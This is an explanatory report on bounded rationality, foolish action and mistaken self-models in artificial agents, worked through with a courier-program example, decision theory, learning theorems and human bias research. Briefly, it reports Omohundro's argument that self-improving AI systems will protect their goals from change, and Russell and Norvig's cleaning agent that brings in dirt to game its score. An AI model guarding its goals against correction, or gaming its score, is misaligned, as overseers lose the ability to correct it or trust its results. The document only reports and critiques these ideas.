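# Bounded rationality and mistaken self-models in artificial agents: does greater intelligence remove foolish action?

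## What makes an action foolish, and what greater capability can mean

Bounded rationality is decision making under limits of computation, knowledge and time. People, firms and computer programs all decide under such limits, so they sometimes act against their own goals. An agent may overlook a better option, hold a false belief about the world or about other agents, or misjudge itself. Its self-model consists of its beliefs about its own abilities, workings, situation and future behaviour, and these can be as wrong as its other beliefs. Economists have studied such errors in people and firms since the 1950s, and computer scientists later studied them in machines. Whether the errors go away as artificial agents become more capable depends a good deal on what "foolish" and "capable" mean.

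### A small decision

Decision theory describes an agent by what it wants, what it believes and how it chooses. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Probabilities express how strongly the agent expects each outcome. Under the standard rule, the agent maximises expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then takes the action with the largest sum.

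Suppose a courier program has to get a parcel to an airport. If it sends the van by the motorway and traffic is light, the parcel catches the early plane, which is worth 100. If there is a jam, the parcel catches no plane, which is worth 0. The back road is slower but reliably gets the parcel onto a later plane, which is worth 70. A program that gives light traffic a probability of 0.8 computes an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 for the motorway, so it should take the motorway. If it gives light traffic a probability below 0.7, it should take the back road.

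The utilities are less arbitrary than they look. Giving the later plane a utility of 70 means that the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and having a 70 per cent chance of the early plane and otherwise nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry sets out the general result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in 1944. If an agent can rank all gambles consistently, and its ranking also satisfies continuity and independence, then some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

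An agent should revise its probabilities when it gets new evidence. Its starting probabilities are called its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a traffic service issues a warning on 90 per cent of afternoons with a jam and, mistakenly, on 20 per cent of those without. After a warning, light traffic has a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and a jam has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of light traffic falls from 0.8 to 0.16/0.34, or about 0.47, and the program should now choose the back road.

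### Foolishness, bad luck and other goals

In this report, an action is foolish if the agent could have taken another action that served its own goals better, but didn't because of a defect in its awareness, beliefs or decision-making.

This excludes bad luck. If the courier hears no warning, takes the motorway and meets a jam anyway, the parcel misses its plane, but the courier has not acted foolishly. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet. They contrast him with someone who crosses a busy road without looking. That person has not seen the approaching truck either, but ignorance is no excuse, because looking first was an available and better action. Listening to the traffic bulletin is likewise an action available to the courier. A program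 that listens before choosing has an expected score of 0.34 × 70 + 0.64 × 100 = 87.8, where 0.64 is the chance of light traffic with no warning. Setting off without listening has an expected score of 80. Not listening therefore lowers the expected score by nearly 8 points, and is foolish provided that listening itself uses up less than that.

The definition also excludes actions that competently pursue a different goal. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning agent scored by how much dirt it cleans up. Some clever agent, they say, will bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly remove it. The householder may think the machine idiotic, but it scores very well. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) similarly say in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models can look irrational because people evaluate them by metrics other than their training goals.

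That diagnosis is only as reliable as the account of the model's goals behind it, and the training objective may not be the trained system's goal. Artificial agents in general raise this problem. Many have no explicit utility function, so "the agent's own goals" has to mean something like the task it has taken on, or the aims that best explain its behavior over many occasions. We cannot infer the goals from the disputed action alone, because every action is optimal under some utility function.

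In the standard theory, whether one action is worse than another depends on the agent's own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable. By that account, a courier who believes, against every bulletin, that the motorway is always clear makes no mistake in taking it. Foolishness has to be a wider notion. Detecting it requires judging the action by better probabilities than the agent's, either those supported by the evidence within its reach or, where the situation recurs, the actual frequencies. Suppose that jams occur on half of all afternoons, but the program still believes the motorway has a 0.8 chance of being clear. It expects 80 from each motorway trip but averages 50, which is 20 less than it would get from the back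 road. That average shows the belief is mistaken, though no single jam would.

Calling an action "foolish" here does not blame the agent, and the distinction between foolishness and bad luck is not always clear. An agent misled by a short, unrepresentative run of afternoons was unlucky in its data, and was foolish only if it trusted that data too much.

### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

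In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that, to maximise expected utility, an agent must know what each option may lead to, attach a definite pay-off to every outcome and rank all the pay-offs consistently. He saw no evidence that people make such computations, or could, in situations that are at all complex.

Simon proposed modeling decision-makers with rules they could actually follow. A man selling his house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, called his aspiration level, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The level rises when good offers come easily and falls when they don't. Economists now call this satisficing, and it can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal sequences. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the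 best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

Has the seller been foolish if he takes $16,000 today when $25,000 would have come tomorrow? Simon derived the lowest price the seller should accept on any day, which equals what he can expect to get if he waits and keeps choosing well. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept the last. He can expect $15,000 on the last day, so he should accept no less than that the day before. With two days left, this rule gives him an expected price of $16,250, which becomes his minimum when three days remain. The calculation is easy, but as Simon noted, it requires virtually complete information about the distribution of future offers. A seller without that information can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

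Finding the best choice sometimes takes more effort than it is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so a perfect reasoner would compute it and bet accordingly. But if computing the digit costs more than the prize, guessing is sensible.

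This leaves open which rule an agent with given limits should follow, and the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave an answer in 1995. They began by rejecting some alternatives. A program may be certain to find the right chess move eventually, but if it takes 10^50 times too long this is no use. Nor does it help much to demand that the agent pick the best sequence of computations for each decision, because picking takes time too, and is often a harder problem than the original one. Russell and Subramanian therefore moved the optimisation from actions to programs. For a machine M, a set of environments **E** and the set L of all programs that M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

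l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L,

where V is the average utility of what happens when M runs l, each environment weighted by its probability. Perfect rationality is the same maximisation taken over every conceivable mapping from observations to actions, including those that no program on M could produce in time. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so under tournament rules at least one has the best expected score at chess. Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which one.

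A bounded-optimal agent can still go wrong on a particular occasion. Their main illustration is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must route each letter before the next arrives. One of their numerical examples has three decision procedures. The fastest takes 2 seconds and has a quality (expected reward) of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, it is optimal to run the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. An agent that does this is unlucky if the deadline falls at the sixth second, because it has to act on the 2-second answer, though the 5-second procedure would have finished had it started at once.

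With a deadline known to be six seconds, the optimal program is the 5-second procedure, the best that finishes in time. But 0.5 is an average, and the procedure will send some letters to the wrong bin because it could not extract a legible address from the image in five seconds. The machine had the evidence and could have chosen the right bin, so the error is hard to blame on luck and was foolish by the definition above. Yet no other program for that machine would do better on average. A program can therefore be bounded optimal and still take foolish actions, because bounded optimality is a property of the program and not of each action. The program is also optimal only for the environments in **E** and their assumed probabilities. A sorter that is optimal for typed envelopes may do badly in a town where people write by hand.

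### Where an error enters

Simon distinguishes the options open to an agent from the options it considers, but he postponed the parallel distinction between actual and perceived outcomes. If we make the same kind of distinction throughout the decision, we find five places where an error can enter. The courier example can illustrate all five.

1. The options considered. A train would deliver the parcel for a utility of 95, but the program never compares it with the roads. It may have left trains out to save time, or it may have no conception of them at all, which is called unawareness.
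2. Beliefs about the world. The program puts light traffic at 0.8 when the frequency is one half.
3. Beliefs about other agents. The program hears a warning and turns to the back road, forgetting that every other courier has heard it too.
4. The self-model. The program values the back road at 70 on the assumption that it can find its way there. It gets lost often enough that 50 would be right.
5. The final choice. The options and the numbers are all correct, and the program still picks the worse road, through a slip in comparing them or because time ran out.

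Beliefs about other couriers and about the program itself have their own headings, though they would also fit under the second, since couriers and programs are parts of the world. They are separate because other couriers act on their expectations of one another, and because a program's estimate of its own driving ability affects which roads it tries and therefore what it learns.

To find where an error entered, one can correct a single item, hold the rest fixed and see whether the choice improves. This test can mislead because errors can cancel, so an agent with fewer errors does not always act better. Suppose the true probability of light traffic is 0.8, which makes the motorway worth 80, and the back road is worth 70. A program that puts the probability at 0.6 values the motorway at 60. If it also underrates its own driving and so values the back road at 50, it still correctly takes the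 motorway. If only its opinion of its driving is corrected, it values the back road at 70 and takes it, which is 10 points worse.

### Four kinds of capability

Capability is how well an agent performs across tasks, and performance can improve without better judgement. Russell and Norvig observe that a pedestrian with radar for detecting falling cargo doors would be more successful than one without it, but no more rational. The gains that do affect judgement can usefully be divided into computation, data, the range of hypotheses and trained skill. New AI systems often gain several of these at once, so it is hard to tell from a better score which one caused the improvement.

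More computation lets the agent take more steps before it must act. The courier can compare more routes and check its sums. Speed can also make up for some kinds of ignorance. Russell and Subramanian construct a single program that doesn't need to know the deadline in advance, provided it receives a signal when the deadline arrives. In their three-procedure example, this program, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the optimal program on the original machine. But if the courier starts from a probability of 0.8, it still gets 80 however fast it calculates.

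More data can change the estimate of 0.8 if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the motorway jams every Friday and on no other working day, but the program assumes that the risk is the same every afternoon. Its estimate of the chance of light traffic will settle at 0.8, which is the correct average across working days. Each Friday it will take the motorway and score 70 points less than it would have on the back road. A thousand more weeks of data will only make it more confident in the 0.8. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its set of hypotheses does not contain the truth.

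A wider set of hypotheses would let the program detect that traffic is different on Fridays, but it would need data to tell the additional hypotheses apart and computation to keep track of them. Even with a perfect model of the traffic, it might never include the train among the options it compares.

Trained skill is competence that an agent acquires by practice or that selection has built into it, and it need not involve any explicit belief. It tends to fit the conditions that produced it. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest. An agent's skill can also improve without a matching change in its self-model. In the first version of the courier's problem, the motorway is worth 80 and the back road 70. If practice raises the true value of the back road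 to 85 but the program still rates its driving as it did before, it will keep taking the motorway. That choice, which used to be correct, is now foolish, even though the program drives better and its results are no worse.

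## The case that capability corrects mistakes

The courier that underrates its driving could find out by taking the back road a few times and recording the results. Many mistakes, like this one, last only because the agent hasn't yet gathered the evidence or done the thinking that would correct them. On the optimistic view, more capable agents do more of both and so act foolishly less often. The best support for this view is two theorems about learning and an argument from economics that inconsistent agents waste their resources.

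### Free information

Suppose an agent gains 10 if an act succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, and it puts the chance of success at 0.6. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and declining has a value of 0, so the agent should decline. Now suppose a free test reveals beforehand whether the act will succeed. The agent will act only after a favourable result, which it expects with probability 0.6. Its expected value rises from 0 to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the test is worth 6.

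A test that is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the act would succeed, is still worth having. The table splits each option's expected value by test result. For example, acting contributes 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 in the favourable column.

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3.2 | −5.2 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose after seeing the result | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

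An agent that decides without the test has to pick one row and take its total. If it waits for the result, it can take the larger number in each column, so its total can't be smaller than that of any single row. This is the whole idea of a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

In general, let K range over the possible states of the world, A over the acts and e over the results of the test. Define

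g(A, e) = Σ Pr(K) Pr(e | K) U(A, K), summed over all K.

This is the entry for act A in column e. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of e times the expected utility of A once the agent has seen e. Deciding now is therefore worth the maximum over A of Σₑ g(A, e), and deciding after the test is worth Σₑ of the maximum over A of g(A, e). Let A* be the best act without the test. The maximum in each column is at least g(A*, e), so the sum of these maxima is at least Σₑ g(A*, e), the value of deciding now. Deciding after the test is worth strictly more unless a single act is best whatever the result. If the test in the example were right only 55 per cent of the time, the agent would decline even after a favourable result, so taking the test would leave its expected utility unchanged.

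The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the theorem to Frank Ramsey, who sketched a version on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey looked at how the value of the best act varies with the agent's probability p. In the example this value is the larger of 0 and 30p − 20, so its graph is flat up to p = 2/3 and then climbs. The 80 per cent test moves p from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.6. Because the graph bends upwards, the same weighted average of the values at the two new points is at least the value at 0.6.

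On this view, Good's result depends on where the agent's probabilities may end up, not on what moves them. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that leaves the observer unsure of what happened, such as a glimpse in bad light. Skyrms shows that it also holds when the agent observes nothing and only thinks about the problem, provided that it trusts the process. For example, if the agent supposes that thinking will bring its probability for a claim to 0.9, its current probability for the claim on that supposition must be 0.9. So the theorem covers extra computation as well as extra data, as long as the computation is free.

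Skyrms also points out assumptions that are easy to miss. The test must not change what it measures. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who reads every result correctly and then picks the worst option.

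Whether an agent accepts free information can depend even on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be if the agent learned it had chosen that act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. An agent that follows evidential decision theory will refuse a free look into the opaque box. It foresees that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so choosing to look would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

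The gain that Good proved is also an expected gain, calculated from the agent's own probabilities, including its estimate of the test's accuracy. Suppose the agent believes the test is right 80 per cent of the time when it is no better than a coin toss. The agent will then act half the time, lose an average of 2 each time it acts, and so average −1 overall, when it would have averaged 0 without the test. To conclude that the agent will do better, and not just expect to, we need some reason to think that its probabilities will become accurate.

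### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a reason for this view in 1962. Let P and Q be the probabilities two agents assign to events in an endless sequence of shared observations. Suppose that any event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest gap between the probabilities the two agents give to any future event. Then dₙ tends to zero with probability 1 under Q.

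The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the data so far. This ratio converges to a positive limit. Once it is close to that limit, new observations barely change it, which means that the two agents predicted those observations with nearly the same probability.

If Q is the process that generates the data, the theorem implies that P's forecasts become as good as those of someone who knew the truth from the start. The condition, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, is that the agents must agree on what events are possible. An agent meets this condition if it gives the true hypothesis some positive prior probability, however small. Suppose that prior is one in a million, and each observation is on average twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under its only rival. Twenty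 observations typically multiply the odds by about a million, which makes the two hypotheses roughly equally probable, and another ten reduce the rival's odds to about one in a thousand.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One begins by expecting heads on 11 per cent of tosses and the other on 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. They still disagree more about the distant future, and the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

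The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't strictly cover this simulation, because both agents spread their prior over all the values between 0 and 1, which gives the exact value 0.65 a probability of zero. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees convergence here instead, so a positive prior probability for the exact truth is sufficient but not always necessary. Ruling out the truth and everything near it does prevent convergence. If one agent is certain that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the other is certain of 70 per cent, neither will change its estimate, however many tosses they see.

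### Inconsistency costs resources

An agent might also hold preferences or beliefs that don't fit together, and the optimist can argue that self-interest gives it a reason to fix them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without getting anywhere better by their own standards. Someone else can also exploit these preferences for profit, in what philosophers call a money pump. If the traveller pays $1 to move from Chicago to New York, another $1 to move to Memphis and another $1 to return to Chicago, they end up where they began with $3 less.

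Inconsistent probabilities allow a similar trick, which Omohundro calls a Dutch bet. Suppose the courier puts the chance of light traffic at 0.6 and of a jam also at 0.6. It will consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if traffic is light, and for one that pays $100 if there is a jam. If it buys both, it pays $120 and collects $100 whatever happens.

Omohundro argues that competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection push agents towards rational behaviour. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting. An AI system that can inspect and change its own design would also have reason to look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper on which he based the talk, Omohundro (2008) concludes that self-improving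 systems will try to approximate the rational agent of economics and will protect their goals from change.

This gives an agent a motive to remove inconsistencies, but not necessarily the ability to find them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's arguments about the aims of advanced AI intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. The proviso about expense also matters, because an agent with many beliefs may do best to leave some contradictions alone. Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter similarly ran the best program its machine allowed and still misrouted some letters.

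More seriously, an agent can be consistent and still be wrong. The courier that believes in a 0.8 chance of light traffic, when the real frequency is 0.5, may have consistent beliefs and preferences, so nobody can sell it a set of tickets that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows the roads could charge it $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if traffic is light, and make $30 a ticket on average. So competitors also put some pressure on an agent to correct false beliefs, if they know better than the agent does and the agent notices why it is losing.

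### What the optimistic case requires

Together, these results describe an agent that welcomes evidence, learns to predict well and has reason to repair its inconsistencies. The results depend on five conditions.

1. The agent gives the truth a positive prior probability or, for a continuous quantity like the coin's bias, doesn't rule out the values around it.
2. The evidence it collects can tell the truth apart from the alternatives. This fails for a self-confirming belief, which keeps the agent from acting in ways that would expose the error.
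3. The agent survives its mistakes. If each trial carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, the chance of getting through a hundred independent trials is about 37 per cent.
4. Information is free, or at least costs less than it is worth. The 80 per cent test in the example is worth buying for 3 but not for 4.
5. The agent updates correctly on what it learns and then acts correctly on the result.

Optimists don't need all five conditions to hold perfectly, as the price of the test illustrates. But more observations of the same kind won't help an agent whose evidence can't settle the question, or one destroyed by its first mistake.

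### Would a superintelligence still make mistakes?

People who write about advanced AI disagree about how far these conditions would hold for a system much more intelligent than any human. Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has. Developers can train a skill well when they can measure the results, as they can by testing an engineering design. To evaluate long-term strategy, however, they have to let the system make decisions and wait years to see whether those decisions advanced its goals. Lee argues that evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to select for strategic skill in humans, and that AI companies don't have that long. He allows that a system with mediocre strategic intuition might still decide better than people, because it can think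 for longer about everything it might regret.

Seth Herd objected in a comment that people acquire wisdom from the recorded successes and failures of others, not mainly by waiting to see how their own decisions turn out, and that an AI system can read those records too. Lee replied that the records are a biased sample, because people pass on surprising stories and ones that confirm what they already believe. So a reader needs some judgement to begin with to learn the right lessons. In terms of the conditions above, Herd thinks the necessary evidence is already easy to obtain, while Lee doubts that it is good enough or that the system would interpret it correctly.

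Someone who accepts Lee's point about early systems can still expect mistakes almost to vanish at some much higher level of intelligence. The main argument is that a superintelligence could predict the world by simulating it from its smallest parts. A model fitted directly to data about human societies, for example, has many adjustable numbers and may fail in new circumstances. A simulation built from millions of identical parts has far fewer, because every part follows the same rule. A superintelligence could therefore fit a simulation of atoms to the data, use it to derive a model of molecules that takes less computation, and work up through cells and people to the whole world. Its predictions would then hold in situations that nobody has observed. Even supporters of this argument make an exception for minds more intelligent than the simulator, since simulating such a mind would amount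 to building it.

Opponents reply that theoretical knowledge comes mostly from people trying things and recording what happened. A system attempting something radically new has no such record to draw on, so it will have to fail a few times first. They also expect more capable systems to take on harder tasks. Proponents respond that existing knowledge already implies a good deal that nobody has worked out, so a powerful reasoner could get many new things right at the first attempt.

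The simulation argument seems to me weaker than it looks. It requires the world to have the same structure as the simulation, which is the positive-prior condition again. It also requires a starting state, which takes very many numbers to specify even though the laws may take few. To predict what will happen in a particular city next week, a simulator needs data on where the inhabitants are and what they believe, and most of that is not in any dataset. The other side's argument about harder tasks is compatible with steady improvement. A system might cut its failure rate on some task from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then move on to tasks at which it fails 10 per cent of the time. Its mistakes would have "almost vanished" if one counts only the old tasks, but not if one counts everything it does.

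Neither position settles how dangerous such a system would be. Humans make many mistakes and still easily outmatch chimpanzees, and a powerful system's errors might do harm it never intended.

### The record in people

Psychologists can test whether people with greater cognitive ability make fewer mistakes. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that the answer depends on the mistake. Across seven studies, many well-known biases were uncorrelated with ability, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), neglect of base rates, the sunk-cost effect, and myside bias (evaluating evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions). People with higher ability scores were also no less prone to certainty effects that violate the axioms of expected utility.

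In a further experiment, other errors did become less common with ability, including probability matching and denominator neglect. In probability matching, people who see a light turn red 70 per cent of the time guess red on 70 per cent of trials. They are right 58 per cent of the time, but would be right 70 per cent of the time if they always guessed red. In denominator neglect, people prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10.

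The two groups of errors seem to differ in whether anything alerts the person to the danger. Myside bias is an example. Some subjects read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4 per cent of them thought that the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4 per cent thought that Germany should ban it. Each person saw one version, so nothing hinted that nationality was the issue, and the more intelligent subjects were just as biased as the rest. When experimenters tell people to ignore their prior beliefs and judge only whether a conclusion follows, more intelligent people do better. On this account, cognitive ability supplies the computing power to override a biased response, but a person must first notice the need to override it.

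Rationality isn't completely independent of intelligence. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* limits the claim that several classic biases are unrelated to intelligence to experiments in which each subject sees only one version of the problem. Much of the research also used university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which tends to hide correlations. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, points out that measures of rationality correlate positively and significantly with measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel problems.

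The bias blind spot is a mistake in people's self-models in which they think they are less biased than others. In 2012, West and colleagues found that it was, if anything, larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication. Most biases are either less common or about equally common among these people, so some journalists were wrong to conclude from the study that intelligent people are more biased.

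These experiments mostly concern single judgements. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, studied whether inconsistent people lose out over many rounds of a game, and whether intelligence explains this. In eight sessions, 256 people took a short intelligence test and then made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. The researchers scored how closely each person's choices matched those of someone maximising a single utility function. Within each session, they split the subjects into quarters by this score and had them play only against others in the same quarter, without telling them about the grouping.

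The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who both cooperated got 48 units each, and two who both defected got 25 each. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the pair would play again, so a player could expect an average of three more rounds with the same partner. A player who defected to gain 2 units could easily lose 23 units in each later round. Each subject played 30 matches, 98 rounds in all.

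The most consistent quarter cooperated about 21 percentage points more often than everyone else and earned about 5 units more per round. The two groups did not differ significantly in the opening round, but the gap grew with play until the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80 per cent of the time and the rest about 50 per cent. Part of the extra income came from more reliable partners, since consistent players played only with one another.

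To explain the gap, the researchers estimated each subject's strategy and how often the subject departed from it. In an action error, the subject fails to make the move their strategy prescribes. In a transition error, the subject loses track of where they are in the strategy, for example by forgetting that the partner has just defected and that it is time to retaliate.

| Estimated error rate | Lower three quarters | Top quarter |
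|---|---|---|
| Action errors, first half | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Action errors, second half | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Transition errors, first half | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Transition errors, second half | 3.8% | 1.8% |

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that rationality, meaning consistency, reduces action errors, while intelligence mainly reduces transition errors. The evidence for such a sharp division is limited. The top quarter also made significantly fewer transition errors, though the difference was small. The claim about intelligence rests mainly on a 2022 study in which Proto and colleagues grouped players by IQ, and the new experiment did not group them this way. Its main comparison of cooperation and earnings also doesn't adjust for intelligence scores, although the researchers found only a mild correlation between intelligence and consistency.

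The results still give Omohundro some support, since less consistent players earned less and every group made fewer action errors with practice. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revisit choices that broke rules they had said they wanted to follow. The subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in only 13 per cent. But practice helped the most consistent players most. Over 98 rounds, each with money at stake, the gap in action errors between them and everyone else widened from about 4 percentage points to 6.

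## Options and events the agent has not thought of

The courier may have had accurate probabilities and done its sums correctly, but it compared only the roads and never considered the train. Agents can overlook events in the same way. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the plant, or go on uprooting it by hand. She considers the risk that the moth won't eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, or that she could use a targeted chemical instead. The moth released in Australia in the 1920s did wipe out the cactus, though some of the country's other imported pest controls ended badly.

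Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. By this standard, people can be unaware of ordinary things. The conservationist has the concepts of a moth and a pest but has not connected them, and might do so with another hour's thought. Early industrialists had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, and thinking longer about where to build a factory would hardly have given them one. More computation can therefore remove some unawareness, but mainly where the agent already has the necessary concepts.

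### Unawareness and probability zero

An agent that gives an event a probability of zero has thought of it and dismissed it. Suppose thieves sometimes rob vans at motorway service stations. A courier that puts the chance of theft at zero can still say what a theft would cost, and it would insure other couriers against theft for a penny. A courier that is unaware of theft has no opinion about it. Asking for its opinion would make it aware, because the question mentions theft.

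Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, make the distinction precise by defining the possible states of the world in terms of acts and consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every act. With two routes and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third route instead, there are 2³ = 8.

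Some discoveries add no states to an agent's model. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, so in this framework they already had states that linked the two, but treated those states as impossible. Karni and Vierø treat syphilis, by contrast, as a consequence that Europeans discovered only after reaching the New World, so none of the Europeans' earlier states could have included it.

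If an agent gives a possible event zero probability, or has never thought of it, ordinary learning does not correct the mistake. Under Bayes' rule, a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and the agent has no prior to update for an event it has never thought of.

### Why the usual model leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe knowledge with a list of states. An event is a set of these states, and the agent knows an event has happened if it happens in every state the agent considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether such a model could also describe what an agent has not thought of, and proposed three axioms.

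1. If an agent is unaware of an event, it doesn't know that the event has happened, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know.
2. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
3. If an agent is unaware of an event, it is also unaware of being unaware of that event.

The usual model adds a condition called necessitation, which requires the agent to know anything that is true in every state. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent is aware of everything.

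To see why, suppose the courier is unaware of theft. The third axiom implies that it is also unaware of being unaware of theft. The first axiom then implies that it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of theft. But by the second axiom, "the courier doesn't know that it is unaware of theft" is true in every state. So the courier doesn't know something that is true in every state, which contradicts necessitation.

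Dropping necessitation alone doesn't help much, because the usual model also assumes that an agent that knows one event knows every event it implies. Every event implies the event containing all states, so an agent that doesn't know that event knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a small model that drops both assumptions and allows some unawareness. But when they added the mild requirement that an agent aware of theft should know that "if there is a theft, there is a theft", an agent unaware of any one event had to be unaware of every event.

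Some economists hoped to model unawareness by letting the agent draw poor inferences. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from John Geanakoplos, a dog barks if a man breaks in and a cat howls if a strange dog does. On a silent night Watson should conclude that nobody has broken in, but he misses the significance of the silence and still thinks all three cases possible. He doesn't know that there is a burglar, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, since he hasn't ruled out the case in which the dog barks and he would know. He therefore seems unaware of burglars. But the model also implies that he is aware of being unaware of burglars, which is absurd, because he couldn't be aware of that without having thought of burglars.

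The difficulty arises because each state is both the analyst's full description of how the world might be and the agent's own description. If the courier has never thought of theft, its own descriptions should leave theft out. The usual model also treats two statements as the same if they are true in the same states, so it can't distinguish a subtle truth about the courier's unawareness from "a jam is a jam".

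*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction by using several lists of states, ordered by how much their vocabulary can express. One list might describe only traffic, and a richer one both traffic and theft. The true state belongs to the richer list, but the unaware courier considers only states from the poorer one, where "the van was robbed" is neither true nor false. The last step of the proof then fails, because "the courier doesn't know that it is unaware of theft" is now true in all the states whose vocabulary includes theft, but in no others. The courier can fail to know this and still know every truth that its own vocabulary can express.

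Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the 1998 theorem against the simpler model doesn't establish its stated conclusion. They distinguish three notions of awareness and think ordinary lists of states may be inadequate for only one of them. Whichever model is right, a courier that can describe only traffic could compute every consequence of its beliefs and still have no estimate of the chance of theft.

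### Making room for a discovery

Suppose the courier now hears about the thieves. It had given a van on the motorway a 0.6 probability of catching the early plane and a 0.4 probability of catching the next morning's. Karni and Vierø propose that the agent take probability from the old outcomes in proportion to what each had. If the courier gives theft 0.20, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

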